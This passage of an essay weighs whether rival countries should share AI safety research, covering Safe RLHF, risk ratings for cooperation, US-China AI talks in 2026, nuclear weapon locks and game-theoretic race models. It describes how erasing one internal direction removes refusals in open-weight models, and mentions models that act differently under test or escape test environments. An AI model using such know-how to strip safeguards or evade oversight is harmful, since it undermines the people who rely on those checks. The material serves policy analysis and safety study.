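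Researchers at Peking University tried to separate the two effects in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Raters judged the helpfulness and harmfulness of each answer separately, and the researchers trained a separate model to score each quality. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Harmful answers to their test questions fell from 53 per cent to under 3 per cent, and raters also found the model more helpful.

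A laboratory could therefore share the model that scores harm and keep the one that scores helpfulness private. But harm in this method means whatever the raters call harmful, so a ministry could build an effective automatic censor by hiring raters who mark criticism of the government as harmful.

Safety research varies a lot in how much it also makes AI more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose almost in step with general ability. Safety scores for hazardous knowledge fell as ability rose, because more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon. Some safety work makes a model less capable. For example, Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and a rival that did the same would make its model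 safer but somewhat worse at hacking.

### Three ways a rival can gain

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a test of general ability and the best Chinese one scores 90. The two countries' joint safety research also adds five points to both models. The world's best score rises to 105, but the gap is still ten points. An American official who cares only about staying ahead of China has lost nothing, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has a reason to object.

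Now suppose the American laboratory already uses the method, so its score of 100 includes the benefit. If it shares the method, the Chinese model rises to 95. The world's best score stays the same, but the gap halves.

A method can also matter without changing either score. Imagine that the Chinese model ignores its instructions in one task out of 50, so no general will rely on it. A safety method cuts this to one task in 5,000, and the army starts to use the model for planning supply routes and choosing targets. The model still scores 90, but it is now fit for military use. RLHF had much the same effect on GPT-3, which could already do many things that ordinary people couldn't easily get it to do.

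Hinton's claim deals best with the first two effects. A method for making AI benevolent would remove a reason not to use the AI, even if it added nothing to the AI's intelligence.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, offer the most detailed scheme for deciding what rivals can safely work on together. They point out that cooperation is already common. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Universities and companies have rules for managing the risks, such as checking partners against sanctions lists, but these rules give little guidance on which topics within AI safety are risky. The scheme therefore focuses on the research rather than the partner's nationality.

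Cooperation between rival countries on AI safety could create four risks. Safety research may advance the world's most capable AI. It may also help the rival more than the country that shares it, which matters most to whichever country is ahead. Cooperation may expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, two countries can't properly estimate what AI hackers could do to a power grid unless one of them describes its grid. Finally, a partner may use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides will use.

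Bucknall and colleagues examine these risks in four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written standards and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

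| Area | Advances the world's best AI | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives chances for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

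Verification is relatively safe for rivals to work on together because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. An inspector who checks that a training run used no more computing power than a treaty allows doesn't need to learn how to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner who helps build the checking system may hide a flaw to cheat later. They suggest publishing the code and paying people to find such flaws.

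Protocols are the best suited for rivals to share because they record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own industries.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also be used to train a weapon system, though a partner would be more likely to notice this on shared machines than on private ones.

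Evaluations can spread techniques that improve a model's performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers need these techniques to find the most dangerous things a model can do, but anyone who learns them can use them to make a model work better.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are judgements. Bucknall and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and give a reason for each rating, but report no measurements and no rule for deciding when a risk becomes moderate. Each rating also covers a broad area. Verification, for example, includes both proving mathematically that a small program does what it should and putting inspectors in a data centre, which carry different risks.

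The ratings also seem inconsistent. Verification and protocols get low risk ratings partly because partners could avoid sensitive topics. Evaluations get a moderate rating for the risk of exposing secrets because some tests concern weapons, even though partners could avoid those tests too. A shared test of whether models invent facts may be no riskier than a shared protocol.

More importantly, the table has no row for methods of training a model to behave well, which would include RLHF and the methods Hinton wants countries to share. The paper mentions that safety research might make a system more suitable for deployment and counts this under the first risk, but doesn't consider it when explaining the ratings. Even verification could have this effect, because an air force that could check a supplier's claims about a model might put the model into service sooner.

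A low risk rating doesn't mean that cooperation is worthwhile, because the paper compares risks, not benefits. Protocols, for example, are safe partly because a rival would learn little new from them. No author lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ratings may not match the Chinese government's view. A Chinese official might think verification much riskier if inspectors could see which American chips had reached China despite export controls.

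### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese institutions took part in the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research first published in 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which followed a meeting in Singapore that May. They included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. If Anthropic's later accusation is correct, operators affiliated with Alibaba were distilling Claude during the meeting. Companies can evidently discuss safety with each other while competing, including in ways that one of them considers theft.

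The consensus uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little risk to themselves. It names certain verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and thresholds for unacceptable risk. The first two match the areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate as safest. They rate evaluations as riskier, but the consensus also considers urgency, and it warns that better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within months.

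Its comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers, explains the idea well but makes it look easier than it is. Neither company wants its planes to be able to attack the other's, but a rival army might want AI that can attack its opponents, and would welcome anything that made that AI more dependable.

The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth part, on preparing society for AI failures and misuse. It also gives more attention to open-weight models and to models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents.

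The passage on areas of mutual interest still draws its examples only from the original three parts. Unfortunately, this leaves out some new research that looks especially easy to share. Better ways to repair software quickly or screen orders for dangerous DNA would protect people in both countries without making anyone's model more capable. The new edition does treat the misuse of open-weight models as a shared problem.

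### A test for dangerous biology

Suppose an American laboratory has a test that shows whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a Chinese laboratory is about to publish a model's weights. Both the Chinese laboratory and Americans have good reason to want the test run on that model.

The test, however, combines several kinds of knowledge: questions, correct answers, techniques for getting the model's best performance, and a threshold score above which the developer should worry. The threshold is fairly harmless to share. A weapons programme may learn from the questions and answers which steps beginners usually get wrong, and the techniques might also make the model better at ordinary biology. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise score could guide someone trying to build a dangerous model, since it would show whether each change had worked.

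Test designers have already made different choices about whether to publish their questions. The WMDP benchmark (2024) consists of more than 3,600 public multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and leaves out the most sensitive material. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical laboratory problems in harder questions, which are private. Early experiments suggest that a laboratory can run a test on a model in a secure environment without revealing the questions. The Chinese laboratory could then learn that its model was dangerous without getting a list of what makes it so.

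### A tool that reads a model's internal states

When a model answers a question, its artificial neurons produce millions of numbers that mean nothing to people. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A good tool for this might reveal that a model was planning to deceive its user even though its answer looked honest. If laboratories everywhere had such a tool, fewer deceptive models would go unnoticed.

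The tool resembles verification because it can check a developer's claim that a model is honest. But unlike a count of computer chips, it can also reveal unknown facts about the model that the developer can use to improve it. This has happened on a small scale. Interpretability researchers found that language models contain parts that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), other researchers used a test based on that finding to help design a new, faster kind of language model.

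People who can read a model's internal states can often change them too. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each, they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether the model refused a harmful request. When they erased it, the model mostly stopped refusing but otherwise worked about as well as before.

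A tool for finding deception may also help someone remove a safeguard. The risk is greater for open-weight models, because an outsider needs a model's weights to alter its internal activity. An American laboratory that kept its own weights secret could share the tool without exposing its own model to this risk, but it might expose the models that Chinese laboratories publish, which people use worldwide.

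### A method for making models follow instructions

A method that made models follow instructions reliably would be harder to judge than either of these. It would prevent many accidents. An AI system that deletes a hospital's records because it misunderstood a request is dangerous in any country, and so is a military system that fires after being ordered not to.

Reliability also makes a model more powerful. Suppose a model has to get all 100 steps of a job right. If it follows its instructions correctly 99 per cent of the time at each step, it finishes the job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Its owner can then trust it with much longer jobs, even though it has no new knowledge.

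Those jobs may be bad. A censor who wants to remove every post about a protest needs a model that applies the rule consistently and doesn't object. An army needs one that carries out a plan as its officers intended. The method would help both at least as much as it would help a hospital. Hinton said in September 2026 that the main concern of present models is to achieve "whatever goal you give them" (Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). If so, making them better at this would be beneficial only if people give them good goals.

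Hinton could reply that this is an argument against sharing methods for making models obedient, and that he wants to share methods for making them benevolent. A model that cared about people as a mother cares about her baby would presumably refuse to help the censor. I think this is the best defence of his claim, because such methods would be less useful to an oppressive government than to anyone else. But a method that could make a model care about all of humanity could probably also make it care only about one nation or party, and the government that received the method would choose whom the model cared about.

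## The argument that sharing safety knowledge protects both sides

A government may know that a safety method would strengthen a rival and still have a selfish reason to share it, because some of the rival's accidents would hurt its own people. The case for sharing rests on five claims:

1. An AI accident or theft in one country can harm others.
2. The rival will build advanced AI anyway.
3. The shared knowledge would make the rival's AI safer.
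4. The rival would use it.
5. The gain is larger than any advantage given away.

None of this requires goodwill. An American official who wants China to lose the race could accept all five claims.

### Harm that crosses borders

In computer security, a theft in one country has already harmed others. The US National Security Agency built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows, then lost control of it. An anonymous group published the tool in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including machines in British hospitals. An AI model that could find such flaws by itself would be worth more to a thief than any single tool.

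Many AI failures, however, harm only the country where they happen. A system that mixes up hospital appointments in Chengdu does not hurt anyone in Ohio. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, names some failures that could spread: the proliferation of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis triggered by a malfunctioning autonomous military system, and large accidents in important parts of the world economy. The first claim supports sharing knowledge that would prevent these failures, but not sharing every safety improvement.

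Chinese models also reach Americans without any accident or theft, because Chinese laboratories publish the weights. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave this as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. It is also a reason to want Chinese laboratories to build better safeguards, although users can remove many safeguards from a published model.

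### Whether the rival will build it anyway

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner defend the second claim. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), they argue that China has plenty of skilled researchers and mainly lacks computing power, which Washington can keep from it for a while but not forever. They add that ten times the computing power brings much less than ten times the performance, so a country with fewer chips need not fall hopelessly behind. They therefore reject Amodei's hope that the United States and its allies could be the only ones with very powerful AI.

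The gap of a few months between the best open and closed models supports them. But Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and Amodei's plan needs only a temporary lead. The claim has to cover using models as well as building them, because American safety knowledge could persuade the Chinese army to rely on a model it already has.

### Whether the knowledge would help, and whether the rival would use it

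Sharing helps only if one side knows something useful that the other doesn't. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers discover, so sharing would give away less of an advantage but also do less good. No laboratory yet has a proven method to share for preventing the gravest danger, AI that escapes human control.

Useful knowledge can also come from China. At the start of 2025, all three of its AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and RAND suggested that the United States could learn from this experience when designing its own scheme.

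The fourth claim is strongest when a method protects the people who would have to adopt it. For example, no government wants AI that disobeys its own officials. The claim is weaker when the method mainly protects foreigners. A filter that stops a Chinese model from attacking hospitals in Texas costs the developer money and annoys some of its customers, but mostly benefits Texans.

Even people with good reason to use a safeguard may neglect it. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977, so that the code would never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

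### An invented example

Suppose country A has a safety method that its rival, country B, lacks. Over the next ten years, B has a 10 per cent chance of an AI accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. Half of that damage would occur in A. The method would halve the chance of the accident.

If A keeps the method to itself, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. If A shares the method, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to $50 billion. Sharing therefore saves A an expected $50 billion, and it saves B the same amount. More generally, if sharing cuts the chance of an accident from *p* to *q*, and A bears a fraction *s* of the total harm *H*, then A gains (*p* − *q*) × *s* × *H*. In this example, the gain is one-fortieth of *H*.

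A should share the method unless it expects to lose more than $50 billion from B's added strength. Suppose A would lose $5 trillion if B overtook it in AI. Each percentage point added to B's chance of overtaking A then adds $50 billion to A's expected loss, so sharing stops being worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than one point. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | A's gain from sharing | Rise in B's chance of overtaking A that would cancel the gain |
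|---|---|---|
| No change | $50 billion | 1 percentage point |
| B has only a 60 per cent chance of using the method | $30 billion | 0.6 points |
| B would have found the method itself after five years | $25 billion | 0.5 points |
| Only a tenth of the harm reaches A | $10 billion | 0.2 points |
| The accident does $20 trillion of damage | $500 billion | 10 points |

Nobody can measure a change of one percentage point in the chance of losing a technological race, so two honest officials could agree on everything else in the example and still disagree about whether to share.

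If B would soon find the method anyway, A loses less by sharing it, but the benefit of sharing also shrinks and may shrink more. Amodei and RAND both think even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

The size of the accident matters most, which helps explain why people who fear a global catastrophe tend to favour sharing and people who mainly fear Chinese dominance tend to oppose it. If the accident killed everyone, the advantage A was protecting would be worthless. A cosmopolitan would also count the harm to B's people, which doubles the gain in the original example to $100 billion. All these figures assume that feeling safer doesn't lead B to take new risks.

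### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s over permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. By 1960 it kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that December were alarmed to find allied planes ready to take off with American bombs, and little except a young American sentry with a rifle to stop a pilot from leaving. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The early locks were fairly simple electromechanical devices.

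In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to hear about them. A Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on the Kremlin's orders. The locks could also reassure Soviet leaders, who feared that West German officers might get control of the American weapons in West Germany.

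Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. RAND writes that the United States "shared technology" with the Soviet Union, which suggests designs or equipment. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the Americans shared only general concepts. In his account, the Soviets learned that such a lock was possible and roughly what it did, but had to build their own. Ding's version fits better with a public speech, which is unlikely to include detailed designs. It also makes the case a weaker precedent for handing over finished tools.

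The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep warheads away from their generals.

The United States gave less to China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1994 on topics such as storing and monitoring nuclear material, but the United States declined to share the locks. The exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. It provided training and equipment, including helicopters and night-vision goggles, but again withheld the locks.

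In Pakistan's case, American government lawyers worried that help with nuclear weapon locks would breach the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons, and weapons experts worried that explaining a modern lock would reveal too much about American warheads. According to RAND, officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. Pakistan had doubts too, since an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Americans disable the weapon. Pakistan says it has developed its own codes.

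RAND attributes much of the difference to earlier contact between experts. American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before, but a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it.

Ding also emphasises how complicated the technology was. In 1962, knowing that a lock could work was much of the help a competent engineer needed. Later locks were deep inside the warhead, so a thief could not bypass them without ruining the weapon. Helping another country install such a lock takes specialists who trust each other and work side by side for a long time. American and Russian laboratories managed this in a joint programme on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005.

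These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. China's exchange ended over spying, and Pakistan had never joined the treaty that worried the lawyers. But if a government waits for an emergency before letting its experts meet a rival's, they may not be able to help when it wants them to.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The motive for sharing weapon locks applies well to AI safety knowledge. A lock protects a government from thieves and from its own subordinates without weakening its control of the weapon, so it benefits both the government and everyone the weapon could hit.

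Some protections for AI can be explained to a rival without revealing anything about the model they protect, just as McNaughton could describe the lock of 1962 without describing a warhead. For example, a developer can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold a model. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them. An American engineer could explain this to a Chinese laboratory, though American spies might prefer that Chinese models stay easier to steal. A laboratory that publishes its weights has less use for the advice, but it may still want to guard a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

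Methods that shape the model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are part of making the model, so a developer can't simply add them afterwards.

Such training methods are more like the later nuclear locks, which engineers built into the weapon and which Washington kept from China and Pakistan. The nuclear record therefore gives less support to sharing these methods than the Soviet case alone would suggest.

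The American government owned its locks and could talk about them whenever it liked, but Anthropic and OpenAI own their safety methods and sell products that depend on them. A government that wanted to give the methods to China would have to persuade the companies, pay them or force them. Engineers could also test a lock by trying to break it, but nobody yet knows how to test whether a training method will still work on a model that is much cleverer than its testers.

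### What the advocates want to share

Most advocates of cooperation want to share less than Hinton does. RAND considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management frameworks, incident reporting, and "red lines", the thresholds beyond which a model's abilities or behaviour call for much greater caution. It admits that even these talks could help China use AI more boldly, but they are less likely to reveal the most sensitive technical details. It thinks they would also build the working relationships that deeper cooperation might need later.

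Brundage and Werner reject the simple rule that countries should share everything about safety and compete on everything else, because safety is too closely entangled with the rest. They want Washington and Beijing to agree on guardrails against catastrophic harm and on ways to check that each side keeps its word, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They also want the United States to undertake large-scale repair of flaws in widely used free software, which would protect people everywhere and require no agreement with China.

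Brundage and Werner's essay adds a political condition that is harder to meet. Washington would have to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise the Communist Party's authority, because Chinese leaders who believe that America will use AI to undermine their rule may cut corners on safety to catch up, or do something worse. A Uyghur exile might reasonably ask why the party deserves that reassurance. Amodei's call for military superiority would also make the reassurance harder for Beijing to believe.

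In the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer have also argued for sharing safety knowledge with China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent Western and Chinese researchers since 2023, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, the participants called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it wherever it is produced. They asked states to prepare together for emergencies and to fund independent research on safety and on how states can verify each other's promises. These requests fit the argument from shared danger, but the scientists can't commit their governments to them.

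Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a less idealistic reason from former American officials, who say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, the talks would be worth holding even if China ignored all the advice. But this reasoning is public, and Chinese officials may say less in a meeting that the other side treats as a chance to gather intelligence.

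China's official proposals go beyond safety. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for countries to share information about threats and respond to emergencies together, but it also promotes open-source AI and wider access to computing power. In Shanghai that month, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

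China's foreign ministry took a similar position in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. American advocates mostly want to share safety knowledge but withhold knowledge that would advance capabilities, whereas Beijing wants help with both. Chinese negotiators have a reason to link the two, because a safety-only agreement would leave American chip controls in place.

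### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI, and a new series of talks began after the visit. In a commentary on the visit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

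Trade negotiators now run much of the US-China dialogue on AI. Fudan University says they were chosen for a practical reason, that they already meet often, and expects the choice to steer the talks towards trade issues such as export controls. The first AI dialogue took place within the September round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but it also makes it easy for either side to use safety as leverage in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

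The September meetings produced a plan for warnings rather than for sharing methods. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposed system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their summit closed without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By the next day, the two governments had announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI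 tensions*).

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the planned channel or what would happen after an alert. It remains unclear whether the November round of talks took place.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a fuller promise in 1971, during the Cold War. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Officers on each side could tell from the text when they had to call. A rule that clear is harder to write for AI, because a model that breaks out of a test may do so unnoticed, and its developer may need days to find out what happened.

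An alert can also reveal what a model can do. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped from its test environment, Beijing would learn that the model was able to escape. The shared-danger argument still supports sending the warning when the model could reach Chinese power stations or banks, because Chinese engineers can't defend against something they don't know about. It supports silence when the developer has already contained the model and the warning would only reveal its abilities.

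Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans need to be involved in any major military action, and that competition over AI would not affect this. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. Without a way to check, each army has to take the other's word that a person approved a strike.

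The meeting didn't settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls either (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including remote access. The timing fits the advice to compete on capability while cooperating on safety, but Chinese state media and commentators had argued since the summer that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026).

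So far the two governments have promised to warn each other and to keep people in charge of major military actions. Neither has publicly offered the other a method for making AI safer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

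## How sharing safety knowledge can increase the danger

Country B might use a shared safety method to develop AI faster. It might also learn from the exchange that it is close to overtaking country A, and cut corners to do so. The calculation in favour of sharing left out both responses, because it assumed that B would go on developing AI as before, only with fewer accidents. Economists and political scientists have modelled both responses mathematically. The models can't predict what a real government or company will do, but they help to identify when a well-meant transfer would increase the danger.

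### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model has four variables:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
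- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The teams are in equilibrium when no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs.

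Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*, and otherwise chooses *Δ*/*e*, which falls as its lead shrinks.

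If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

Teams may not even know their own capability, for example because nobody yet knows which approach will work. In that case, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), again capped at 1.

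Suppose *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and an American team has a capability of 1.5 and a Chinese team 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the American team chooses safety of 0.75 and the Chinese team 0.6. The American team wins by 0.75 to 0.6 after subtracting safety from capability, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the American team sees that its lead is only 0.3 and cuts its safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 per cent.

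If the Chinese team's capability had been 0.4, the same knowledge would have helped, because the American team would have seen that it was 1.1 ahead and chosen complete safety. The table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
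| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Learning about the rival raises the risk in the top two rows but lowers it in the bottom row, where cutting corners matters more than skill and enmity is moderate. More competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the top row rises to 67 per cent.

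The information in this model is about how capable each team is, so the result applies to what an exchange reveals about capability, and not directly to a method for making AI safer. If an American laboratory shares its models' scores on a test for dangerous abilities, a Chinese laboratory can work out how far behind it is. An incident alert may reveal the same thing.

Sharing might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust. In the top row, hiding capabilities from the rival lowers the risk from 42 to 33 per cent, but halving the enmity lowers it to 23 per cent even if everything stays public. Sharing could therefore reduce the overall risk if it made the rivals much less hostile, but at least in this case, it would increase the risk if they stayed just as hostile.

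### When disclosure makes a race safer

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team that leads by *k* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a team wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent if *m* is 10. The original model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

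More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. Decisiveness also changes the effect of disclosing capabilities. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m*, which measures decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. When *m* is 6, a team with a lead of 0.3 wins 86 per cent of the time. If luck will probably decide the race, two teams that know they are evenly matched gain little from cutting safety, so both become careful. A team that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, has more reason to keep taking risks.

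Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Honest figures from Moscow might have prevented some of this buildup.

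Their example of dangerous openness is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were close in capability, and the United States sped up its own programme, failing to launch a satellite in December before succeeding in January. But the rocket that carried Sputnik was a Soviet intercontinental missile. Americans were reacting to the boasts and the launch at the same time, so the two cases are hardly separate tests of the theory. Both are also better evidence of haste than of neglected safety.

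In the models above, each team chooses its safety once. Disclosure matters in another way if rivals can keep responding to each other, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. Each firm may hold back because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep new models hidden for a long time before release, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

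But better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists modeled firms that each have some doubt about whether their rival would ever stop. If trust is moderate, faster news of a rival's decision can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so neither does. Even faster news can restore restraint, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to follow almost at once.

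American and Chinese laboratories already know a good deal about each other's published models, so disclosing more about those models would change little. The important secrets are about unreleased models. Revealing them could calm the rivals or alarm them, depending on how close the models are in capability, and neither side can know that until they share the information.

### Risk compensation

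A safety method can also backfire without revealing anything about capability, if people take more risks because the method makes each one less dangerous. This is called risk compensation. In 1815, Humphry Davy invented a lamp that was less likely to ignite the gas in coal mines. A British parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mining accidents in Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp came into use and 538 in the 18 years after. Deaths per tonne may well have fallen, but the committee attributed the higher total to owners mining far more coal, some of it from seams that had previously been too gassy to work.

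The same can happen with AI. Suppose a safety technique multiplies the danger at a given pace of development by *f*, and the developer's response to it multiplies the danger by *r*. Total danger is then multiplied by *f* × *r*, so it rises only if *r* is greater than 1/*f*. If a technique halves the danger, the total rises only if the response more than doubles it. A response that raises the danger by half still leaves the total a quarter lower. If a technique removes 90 per cent of the danger, the response must make development more than ten times as dangerous for the total to rise. If it removes only 10 per cent, an increase of just over 11 per cent is enough.

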